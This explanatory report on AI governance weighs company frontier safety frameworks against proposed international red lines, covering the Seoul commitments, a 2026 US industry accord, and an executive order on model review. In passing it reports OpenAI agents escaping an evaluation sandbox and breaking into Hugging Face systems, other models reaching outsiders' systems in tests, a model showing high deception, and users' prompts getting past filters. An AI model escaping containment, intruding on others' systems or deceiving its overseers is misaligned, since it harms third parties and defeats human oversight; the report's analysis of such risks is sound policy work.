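# Can AI companies' own risk thresholds replace international red lines?

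## Company thresholds, international red lines and the Seoul commitments

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI company states in advance how dangerous a new model would have to be before the company treated it differently. "Frontier" refers to the most capable general-purpose models of the day, which OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and a dozen or so other firms train. An international red line is a use or behaviour of AI that states agree to prohibit outright. Some governments, companies and commentators make the substitution argument, which is that the frameworks make such prohibitions unnecessary, or at least do the job better. Judging this argument requires knowing what the companies have promised. The wording of most of those promises, if not their origin, goes back to a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

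The frameworks share a few terms. A capability threshold is a level of model ability that triggers stronger protection. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, describes them as the points at which the company must have a mitigation plan or suspend deployment until it has dealt with the risk. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk of a capable model, such as training it to refuse certain requests, limiting who can use it, or guarding its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run elsewhere).

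A stop condition is a circumstance in which a company says it will halt a model's development or release. METR, a research non-profit that tests frontier models, compared three companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found stop conditions in all of them for cases where the developer's safeguards prove insufficient. Some frameworks also have a competitor clause, which lets a company relax its safeguards when a rival proceeds without comparable ones.

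Red lines come from a different tradition. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), Jackson, Raman and colleagues trace them to the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel landmines, which rest on the view that some risks must be prohibited, not just managed. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, divides AI red lines into two groups. Some forbid people to use AI for certain purposes, such as mass surveillance of public spaces. Others forbid AI systems to behave in certain ways, whoever instructs them, and require developers to build systems that will not behave in those ways.

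### Help with a biological weapon, under each kind of rule

Campaigners for red lines and AI companies both worry that AI could help someone make a biological weapon. A red line might prohibit any AI system from giving an unauthorised person detailed, practical help with such a weapon, however that person phrases the request. The rule would apply to every developer in every state that had agreed to it, regardless of the model's capability. The developer would also carry the burden of proof. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* compares this to nuclear power, where an operator must demonstrate an extremely low probability of failure before the plant may run. A developer who could not offer a comparable demonstration would have to redesign the system.

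A company's capability threshold is based on uplift, meaning how much a model adds to what a would-be attacker could do without it. The company decides in advance what level of uplift would worry it, often some version of "meaningful help to a novice", and tests new models against that level. It releases models that fall short with ordinary protections. If a model reaches the level, or if the tests cannot rule out that it has, the company adds safeguards and then judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Usually it releases the model. The stop condition applies only if no available safeguard reduces the risk enough.

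Several companies went through this procedure in 2025. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, records that they released new models with additional safeguards because testing before release could not rule out meaningful help to novices in developing biological weapons. This is how the companies' rules are meant to work. Under the red line, the same test result would have counted against release, because developers would have had to remove the doubt. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* concludes that "probably they cannot" do so for many current language models, partly because nobody can yet reliably trace why a model produces a particular output, and partly because determined users keep finding prompts that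 get past its filters.

So the two rules can lead to opposite decisions about the same model and evidence. Someone who thinks the 2025 releases were reasonable has a reason to prefer thresholds, while someone who thinks "we could not rule it out" should have stopped them has a reason to want a prohibition, but has to accept that it might keep useful products off the market for a long time.

Both kinds of rule are hard to word precisely. Jackson and colleagues write that "meaningful uplift" identifies the right danger but lacks the numbers needed for consistent enforcement. They also treat a model's capabilities as sources of risk, not as risks in themselves. A test may show that a model can do something without showing how likely anyone is to be harmed. A company could instead limit risk directly, for example by capping the probability of an attack that kills a given number of people. That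 comes closer to what the public wants to know, but risk is far harder to measure than capabilities, so most thresholds describe capabilities instead.

A red line against "power-seeking" by an AI system would also be vague, since it is hard to say whether a persuasive answer or a request for more computing power should count. A ban on systems that copy themselves without human approval is easier to write, because copying is an identifiable act. International red lines differ from company thresholds in who settles doubtful cases. A company decides what its own vague threshold meant, but a regulator or another government can dispute the reading of a vague prohibition between states.

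### What the companies promised in Seoul

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit. The summit was the second in a series of intergovernmental meetings that began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the 16 organisations that had agreed to the commitments. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. More organisations joined later, bringing the total to 20, according to a February 2025 update to the UK government's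 *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

Each company committed to publishing a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris. The second paragraph of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024) requires companies to set out "thresholds at which severe risks posed by a model or system" would, "unless adequately mitigated", count as "intolerable". A severe risk therefore becomes intolerable when the company has failed to reduce it enough, and the same capability may be tolerable with good safeguards.

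The company has to explain how it chose its thresholds and give specific examples of situations that would cross them. It may define them by what a model can do, how much risk it is estimated to pose, what safeguards it has or where it is used, as long as it is possible to check whether a model has crossed them. It should take advice from "trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate". The thresholds should align with any relevant international agreements to which that government is a party.

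That last provision shows that the drafters in Seoul expected companies to fit their thresholds to whatever states agreed among themselves, which would make little sense if the thresholds were meant to replace such agreements.

In the fourth paragraph, the companies promise to continue developing and deploying a model only if they assess that the residual risk, the risk left after safeguards, would stay below the threshold. In the extreme case, where no mitigation can achieve that, they "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". This is the strongest sentence in the document because it covers development as well as release. A company that kept to it would have to stop work on the model, not just withhold the finished product. But each company makes the assessment itself, against a threshold it wrote, and nobody outside the company can overrule it.

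In the remaining paragraphs, companies commit to report publicly on how they carry out the commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree that outweighs the benefit to society. They also commit to explain "how, if at all" governments, academics and the public take part in assessing their models. Companies may change their approach as the science develops if they publish the change and their reasons.

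People who welcomed the commitments on the day disagreed about what they were, and some saw them as a first step. Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, called them "red lines", by which she meant the points where development would become dangerous "without adequate mitigation". She was describing thresholds, but "red lines" suggests prohibitions, and the two have been easy to confuse ever since. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* even lists the Seoul commitments under multilateral red lines. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, called the commitments an important step and said they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, thought they helped to lay a foundation for domestic regulation.

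There was reason to question whether companies would keep such promises. At Bletchley, four leading developers had agreed to let a British government institute test their systems before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had yet to provide that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). When Computer Weekly asked the British technology department whether voluntary commitments were enough, the department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

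Companies have a fairly good record of publishing frameworks. OpenAI already had one before Seoul. By the spring of 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Cohere, Naver and G42, among others, and Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a framework during 2025. But the frameworks score poorly on the scale in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), where a company that adopted every leading practice of its peers would score 54%, three times the median.

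### What the governments promised

On the second day of the summit, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union signed the Seoul Ministerial Statement. According to the text reproduced in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), they acknowledged a role in working with companies, academics and civil society to identify the thresholds at which the risks of frontier AI would be severe without appropriate mitigations. They hoped to have proposals ready for consideration before the Paris summit.

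The ministers also named two kinds of AI capability that could pose severe risks. One was meaningful help to non-state actors, such as terrorist groups, in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. The other was a system's ability or tendency to evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers reaffirmed the existing treaties on these weapons, which gave states a prohibition to build on, although it predates AI systems that can coach a novice. States had no comparable prohibition for systems that escape human control.

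In the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, said companies would establish "thresholds of risk beyond which they won't release their models", while countries would "collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe". If both had happened, outsiders could have compared each company's thresholds with a public standard.

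The ministers' commitment was still weak, because they promised only to work on proposals for thresholds, not to set thresholds or prohibit anything. China took part in the discussions but did not sign. Oddly, this meant that Zhipu.ai, a Chinese company, had made a promise about severe risk to the British and South Korean governments, while its own government had not joined the parallel promise between states.

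Bengüsu Özcan of the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, wrote *AI risk thresholds* in the months before the Paris summit, the deadline for the Seoul commitments. She proposed that governments use the summit to agree on the need for standardised thresholds, adopt rough qualitative ones to refine later, settle on common terms, and create national bodies to apply the result. She pointed to civil nuclear power, aviation, food and pharmaceuticals, where risk thresholds are international and countries adopt them through treaties or their own regulations. She argued for acting early because an imperfect threshold protects people better than none while the science matures. Defenders of company frameworks can reasonably object that a hasty line might be in the wrong place and hard to move.

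The summit, held in February 2025, produced no common thresholds. Its joint statement covered inclusive and sustainable AI, inequality and help for developing countries. Business Standard (2025) reported that 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union signed it, and that the United States and the United Kingdom refused. The British government had presided over the Seoul text less than a year before, though under a different prime minister. In September 2025 the organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines were still urging governments to reach a first agreement by the end of 2026.

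The New Delhi summit in February 2026 moved further away from thresholds and red lines. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a shift in the summits' focus from the existential risks of frontier AI at Bletchley to the practical impact of AI in India. This time the United States, the United Kingdom and China all endorsed the closing declaration. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) puts the total at 88 countries and international organisations, but the text they endorsed is thin. The full version in NewsX's *What is Delhi AI Declaration signed by US, Russia, China* (2026) uses the word "voluntary" ten times and does not mention thresholds. On security, the official text from India's Ministry of External Affairs recognises the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures". Companies also made new pledges in New Delhi, but according to Global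 Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026), these concerned data on how people use AI and the testing of models in more languages.

### Four objections

By 2026 the companies had done most of their half of what Donelan described, while the governments had done almost none of theirs. The substitution argument has practical appeal because company thresholds already exist, the people who write them know the models, and a company can revise a framework in weeks, while a treaty may take a decade. Industry self-regulation, in which firms write rules and apply them to themselves, with or without outside audit, also has a long history in other hazardous industries, and its results can be examined. There are four objections to the argument, each best treated as a question to ask of particular cases.

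Under the Seoul commitments, companies set their own risk thresholds, with advice from governments where they find it appropriate. A company that has spent heavily on a model has an interest in finding its risks tolerable. That does not prove it will judge badly, but it is a reason to look at what companies did when a model came near a threshold.

The Seoul commitments let a company revise its approach, including its thresholds, if it publicly explains the change. A company may do this because the science has improved or because the old threshold had become inconvenient, and an outsider reading the new document cannot always tell which. A competitor clause goes further by making one company's safeguards depend on the conduct of its least careful rival.

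The Seoul commitments apply only to the twenty organisations that signed them. Signatories can also differ on which dangers need a threshold and on whether customers such as armed forces fall under the same rules as everyone else.

A state that suspects another of breaching the Biological Weapons Convention can lodge a complaint with the United Nations Security Council. A government that suspects a foreign AI company of ignoring its own threshold can write to the company, but the threshold gives it no comparable international complaint procedure.

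## The United States' choice of self-policing over international control

The United States has acted more openly than any other government on the argument that companies' own thresholds can replace international red lines. On 23 September 2026 its representative told the United Nations Security Council that the country would accept no global regulator for AI. Six days later President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed a one-page accord in which the companies promised to monitor themselves. "They're really going to be policing each other," Trump said afterwards, according to the reporter David Sanger (2026). Even critics of this policy accept parts of the reasoning behind it.

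### The reasoning

The engineers who train a model know more about it than any official or diplomat. *Trump's AI Accord*, a legal commentary in National Law Review, gives this as a reason to favour company controls with outside auditors, since a regulator who tried to prescribe every technical safeguard could soon be enforcing obsolete rules. The argument is good for tests and safeguards but weaker for thresholds, because whoever sets a threshold also decides how much danger other people should put up with. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued in an October interview for lighter regulation because the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for the benefits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026). He may be right about the trade, but understanding how a model works does not qualify anyone to make it on behalf of people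 in other countries.

Companies can also change their rules faster than diplomats can. The UN's work on cyberattacks is a fair comparison. *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, an Indian Express article by an adviser on defence and technology policy, recounts its history. A group of government experts first met in 2004 and took until 2015 to produce 11 voluntary norms. It deadlocked in 2016–17, after which the General Assembly set up two parallel tracks, one sponsored by Russia and one backed by the United States. The permanent body that eventually followed still makes no binding rules, while AI capabilities change every few months.

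Quick revision matters most for rules that refer to what models can do. A company has to revisit an uplift threshold whenever models or tests improve, whereas a ban on giving strangers practical help with a biological weapon could stay the same for ten years. States would have to go through the slow process of agreeing on the ban only once, and could leave the tests to a technical body.

Those tests already exist, and a treaty body would probably have to start by using them. In July 2023, seven American developers made voluntary pledges to President Biden, set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023). They promised that their own staff and outsiders would red-team models, or deliberately try to make them do harm, in areas including biology and cyberattacks.

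Three years later, the tests themselves had become a hazard. In July 2026, as Stanciuc (2026) recounts in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from the sealed environment of an internal evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions over five days. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its models reached outsiders' systems during similar tests. Sanger writes that companies discovered virtually all of the recent misbehaviour after the fact. The companies do have tests, but it is much less clear that the tests work well enough to rely on.

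A company that breaks a published safety promise may lose customers, and it may also break the law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, can act against firms that deceive the public, and a false statement about safety could count as deception. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the FTC has opened an investigation into several AI companies over possible unfair or deceptive practices, and predicts that the agency will compel testimony and documents. Sanger reports that in September OpenAI stopped work on a model called GPT-6.1 Astra that had shown high levels of deception. No treaty required OpenAI to stop, which makes this a good example for defenders of self-regulation.

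However, deception law penalizes companies for breaking promises but not for making weak ones, so a careful company lawyer has reason to advise promising less.

David Sacks, Trump's chief adviser on AI until early 2026, added the argument that states will not agree in time, writing that the September accord was "far better than waiting years for some international agreement that would probably never happen". Sanger doubts that voluntary rules are enough but thinks Sacks is right about the delay. Biden's officials needed about 18 months to get China to agree to a single sentence leaving decisions about nuclear weapons to humans. When China's president, Xi Jinping, visited Washington in September 2026, the only concrete result on AI was a plan for experts from the two countries to start talking.

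### Who claims how much

The boldest version of the argument that companies' own thresholds can replace international red lines is that red lines are unnecessary. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, comes closest to holding this view. He told the UN Security Council that a prosperous future depended on "sovereign nations", "responsible companies" and free people, not on a global regulator, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*.

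He objects to international authority as much as to prohibition. American legislators would regulate for Americans, he said, and other governments should do the same for their own people. That position is coherent, but it depends on legislators acting. Baker Botts' lawyers write that the administration has repeatedly rejected calls for sweeping federal legislation. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that, on the day of the accord, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

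The companies themselves claim less for self-policing. Those that signed the September accord treat company rules as sufficient for now, but write that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The companies that made the 2023 pledges were more definite about regulation. They intended their pledges to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

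Others see company rules as preparation for binding ones. Ben Buchanan, a Johns Hopkins professor who helped to write the 2023 pledges and has since consulted for Anthropic, told Sanger that Biden's team had recognised that voluntary pledges would not be enough. Biden followed the pledges with an executive order, which Trump revoked. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for binding regulation like that of cars, aircraft and drugs. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) describes the heads of major AI firms as pleading with the UN to set controls. If company thresholds made international rules unnecessary, the people who run the companies would probably say so, but several of the most prominent are asking for outside control.

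The Los Angeles Times columnist discounts such appeals because he thinks the industry welcomes regulation only when it has designed the regulation itself. His historical examples also bear on the phrase "for now", because stopgaps can last a long time when nobody has set a date for replacing them. Hydraulic mining, which used jets of water to strip hillsides for gold, had devastated parts of the Sacramento Valley before an American court in effect outlawed it in 1884. Doctors identified black lung in coal miners in the mid-19th century, but the federal government did not begin to regulate coal dust until 1969.

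### Refusing global control at the United Nations

Kratsios's speech in September 2026 restated an established position. A year earlier he had told the Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. According to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he spoke at the New Delhi summit in February 2026 about rejecting global governance in favour of "real AI sovereignty". On 22 September Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme of control", and Kratsios quoted him to the Council the next day. Kratsios said the United States was open to international dialogue as long as it did not become governance.

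France had convened that meeting, the Council's first specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Amodei and Altman spoke, as did Yoshua Bengio as co-chair of a UN scientific panel on AI. Bengio said that companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks "yet offer no convincing technical solutions", and he called for governments to license frontier models. He also dismissed the companies' claim that competition traps them in a race, saying that they could slow down if they chose. Neither account supports replacing international red lines with the companies' own thresholds. If competition does trap the companies, each of them needs an outside rule that also restrains its rivals, and if it doesn't, they have been choosing to move fast.

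China's position complicates the claim that states cannot agree. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Council that technology companies should accept "regulation by law and oversight by the public", according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reports that China does not oppose international oversight within the UN. The deadlock that Sacks predicted is therefore partly a result of American policy, and the United States cannot fairly cite the lack of a prohibition as proof that negotiation is hopeless while refusing to negotiate one.

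He may still be right about the outcome. Around the time of the Council meeting, twenty countries and the European Union called for keeping AI under human control, possibly with a global oversight body, but China and India did not sign. The UN cyber talks also dragged on for years with the United States taking part.

The United States does sign international agreements on AI when they concern something other than dangerous models. In November 2026 it and nine partners, including the United Kingdom, Japan and India, signed a declaration on AI supply chains, promising to cooperate against the theft and smuggling of sensitive technology (VOA, *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*, 2026). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term Trump wants to use instead of "artificial intelligence". American officials have also discussed an emergency mechanism with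 China for reporting serious AI incidents to each other. VOA reported that in mid-November the mechanism was not yet working and communication still depended largely on direct contact between senior officials.

### Executive Order 14409 and its classified tests

The American government has not left the companies entirely to themselves. In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which provides for a voluntary review of frontier models before release. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) explains that a group under the National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic intelligence agency, was to write a framework under which developers would give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it. It adds that the benchmarks are classified and that the NSA's director decides which models the review covers. The order disclaims any "mandatory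 governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Venable's *New EO on AI, Innovation, and Security* (2026) nevertheless predicts that companies will probably take part, because the market might come to expect it.

The government can now draw its own line between ordinary and dangerous models, as ministers in Seoul had hoped governments would, but the public cannot see where the line is. By August the White House had said it would keep the framework secret. In September a coalition of organisations asked for its release, arguing in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that Congress needed to see it while drafting its own legislation.

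De Mooy accepts that officials should examine powerful models before release and that some technical detail should stay secret. She points out that American export rules have long combined openness with secrecy. For encryption, the government published the key length at which controls applied but kept its assessment methods classified. For AI, she wants to know which capabilities trigger a review, how long it can last, who chooses the organisations that get early access, how a developer can appeal, and what the public will learn. After the government reviewed OpenAI's GPT-5.6, she writes, it was still unclear when the 30 days began, what justified an extension, and what happened when time ran out.

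Company frameworks are more transparent than classified thresholds because anyone can read a company's published thresholds and notice when it changes them. Secrecy also does nothing to reassure other states, which cannot tell whether the United States is applying a strict standard or any standard at all.

The government applied direct pressure alongside the voluntary review. According to Ramzanali and Lenhart's *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (2026), the Commerce Department used export controls in June to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit the release of its next model. Anthropic's suspension lasted 19 days by De Mooy's count, and OpenAI's restricted rollout lasted two weeks. Informal negotiations ended both.

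The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result the functional equivalent of a licensing regime, which Congress never authorised. Juan Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, has a similar worry. He thinks the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and could threaten constitutionally protected speech.

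Anthropic had made its models available on its own judgement, and US officials overrode it within weeks. The administration tells the UN to trust responsible companies, but it did not treat Anthropic's own assessment as enough when a model alarmed officials. It relied on state power, which was available in this case because the company was American.

### The accord's four layers and its verbs

The accord of 29 September 2026 bears the subtitle "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Trump signed it, as did Amodei for Anthropic, Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Elon Musk for xAI and Mark Zuckerberg for Meta. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* reproduces most of the text. It describes four layers of "controls and audits" for each company:

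1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment. The areas include cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and the controls should also stop models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and sees that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the same controls.
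4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from everyone above and ensures that the company acts on them.

Banks and listed companies work in much the same way, because managers should not be the only judges of their own controls. The third layer is the most valuable because it brings in somebody who did not build the model. But the auditor checks whether controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. A developer that consistently applied a very permissive threshold could pass the audit.

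None of the layers includes a capability threshold or a stop condition. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI had all gone further in Seoul, promising not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not bring below their own thresholds. The accord does not cancel that promise, but it does not mention it either.

The accord's signatories write that they "believe" each company "should" implement the four layers. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* gives the view of a former negotiator for the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investments in American companies for security risks. The negotiator says a government lawyer would strike both words from a CFIUS agreement, because nobody can show that a company has broken a commitment worded that way. The firmer "will" appears only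 near the end, where the companies say that they "will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices".

This reading is fair, though slightly too harsh. The signatories also write that each of their companies is "committed to doing this", whether or not the law requires it, which is a real but loosely worded commitment. The Tribune overstates it by reporting that the document "mandates" the layers.

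CFIUS may accept a company's promise only if it is effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The accord does poorly on each count:

- *Effective.* The negotiator's main complaint is that nothing in the accord changes the companies' commercial incentive to keep testing more capable systems.
- *Verifiable.* An outsider could confirm that a company has an auditor and a board committee, but could hardly confirm that the controls work, since the accord sets no technical standard for auditors to apply.
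- *Monitorable.* Audit reports go to the company's own board, and the accord names no federal agency to supervise compliance.
- *Enforceable.* The accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding".

The test is demanding, because CFIUS can legally impose conditions on a transaction and nobody had such power over these six companies' controls. Still, a promise meant to replace a treaty should have to meet a test at least as strict as one made for a corporate takeover.

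Much of this was also true of the 2023 pledges. Seven companies made them in July, and the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) records eight more in September, for a total of fifteen, compared with the accord's six. The negotiator considered the earlier text more detailed, and it covered societal risks as well as weapons and hacking. It applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market. Since no comprehensive federal law on the same issues followed, the 2023 pledges arguably remain in effect under their own terms.

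Sanger finds that the accord goes further in one respect, because the companies committed to embedding outside experts in their development work, with the power to raise the alarm. The accord's wording is narrower and calls for each company to "partner with" an external auditor or evaluator. Sanger traces the idea of resident experts to the inspectors whom the International Atomic Energy Agency sends to nuclear sites, and Amodei had included it in an essay a few weeks before the signing.

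Two weeks after the signing, Londono defended the accord in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), calling it in many ways a positive step towards a self-regulation standard. He likes its flexibility and the freedom it gives companies to choose their auditors, and he looks to the FTC for enforcement. But in his later article he notes that nobody has named an agency to judge whether companies are keeping to the accord, or said what would count as failure.

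The Cato analyst and the former CFIUS negotiator see much the same gaps, but they differ over whether the government can fill them without doing more harm than good. Londono sees the summer's improvised sanctions as a warning against giving officials more discretion, while the negotiator, by training, leans towards binding terms. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has suggested something in between, a self-regulatory body like the one that oversees American stockbrokers. Other proposals would have every frontier company accept the same limits on capability. Both approaches would put companies under rules they could not rewrite alone, but would not by themselves bind a developer in another country.

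### What the signatories have done since

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of it, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The group first met at the end of the month. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is a vice chair, and part of the group's task is to consider how existing liability law might apply to AI companies. Applying that law could in time give the companies' promises some legal weight.

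The companies met members of the task force on 3 December, nine weeks after the signing, and agreed on the deadlines listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December, each company was to have an internal team and an external auditor, and to announce a process for putting its controls in place. Minimum internal standards for those controls were due by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim to" have a board committee meet by then to review compliance.

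These dates are better than "believe" and "should" because an outsider can check whether a company has hired an auditor. But the auditors are due a month before the minimum standards, so at first they may have little to audit against. The standards are also "internal", which suggests that each company will write its own, and the White House announced no plan to publish them or the auditors' findings.

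The task force was also given a deadline of 120 days from its creation to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The report is therefore due at the beginning of February 2027, just after the companies' standards.

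## How far company thresholds match the proposed red lines

The September accord contains no thresholds, so any claim that companies have already dealt with the worst dangers of AI has to rest on the companies' own frameworks. The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta closely match the red lines that scientists and campaigners have proposed for biological weapons, and loosely match those for AI systems that escape human control. They contain no equivalent for most of the uses of AI that campaigners want to ban.

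### Two lists of proposed red lines

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are meetings at which leading Chinese and Western scientists discuss the dangers of AI. Andrew Yao, Yoshua Bengio, Zhang Yaqin and Stuart Russell started them in October 2023, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*. The Beijing meeting of March 2024 produced IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), usually called the Beijing statement. It has five red lines:

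- *Replication or improvement.* An AI system must not be able to copy itself, or build a successor as capable as itself, unless people approve and help.
- *Power seeking.* It must not act to "unduly increase its power and influence".
- *Weapons.* It must not give anyone substantial help in designing weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological and chemical weapons conventions.
- *Cyberattacks.* It must not be able to carry out, on its own, attacks that cause serious financial losses or comparable harm.
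- *Deception.* It must not be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other four lines.

The scientists put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to show by tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proof that their systems would not cross the lines. They wanted to use thresholds alongside the red lines, with governments registering models and training runs above certain levels of computing power or capability. They also wanted access to world markets to depend on whether a developer's home country met a common standard. On the second day they took the proposal to senior Chinese officials, who were enthusiastic, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*.

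The second list comes from the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched at the United Nations in September 2025. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award. Some signatories work for the companies whose promises are at issue, among them Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer.

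The organisers reserve red lines for uses or behaviours "too dangerous to permit under any circumstances". They give ten examples but endorse none, because they want scientists and diplomats to settle the wording. Six concern how people use AI: delegating nuclear launch decisions to it, killing with weapons that lack meaningful human control, mass surveillance and social scoring, passing AI off as a person, harming children, and manipulating whole populations. The other four concern the systems themselves and cover cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, unauthorised self-replication or self-improvement, and systems that nobody can shut down once control is lost.

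### The comparison, item by item

The comparison uses the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, the second version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, also from April 2026, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last updated in April 2025. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

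| Proposed red line | Proposed in | Company thresholds | What a threshold triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Both lists | All four companies | Safeguards before release. At OpenAI's higher level, safeguards during development too |
| Cyberattack | Both lists | OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, but not Anthropic | As for weapons |
| Self-replication | Both lists | None specific to it. OpenAI treats it as a research topic | At OpenAI, work on tests and threat models |
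| Self-improvement | Both lists | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, measured by how far AI automates or speeds up AI research | Tighter security, monitoring and safeguards |
| Loss of shutdown | Global Call | None specific to it. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have broader thresholds for loss of control | Risk assessments, and more safeguards if the company thinks them necessary |
| Deception | Beijing statement | Part of broader thresholds at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A research topic at OpenAI | Risk assessments and reports |
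| Mass surveillance | Global Call | None | Nothing |
| Impersonation of humans | Global Call | None | Nothing |
| Autonomous weapons | Global Call | None | Nothing |
| Nuclear command | Global Call | None | Nothing |

Company thresholds match the proposed red lines most closely on weapons. Anthropic has one threshold for models that could significantly help people with an undergraduate science degree make and use known chemical or biological weapons, and another for models that could do the work of the few hundred specialists able to devise new ones. Google DeepMind also covers radiological and nuclear weapons, and has added a lower "tracked" level for attacks that would do significant but not severe harm.

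Anthropic publishes both its own plans and its recommendations for the whole industry, and for new types of weapon the two differ. It plans to extend its existing protections to more uses of its models, identify the most worrying routes to such weapons, and advise policymakers. It recommends that every developer go further and make theft or misuse unlikely even by well-funded attackers, but adds that it "cannot commit to following" its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. It writes that the best way to carry them out is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and decide whose safety arguments are adequate. Anthropic is therefore hardly claiming that its own thresholds replace outside rules.

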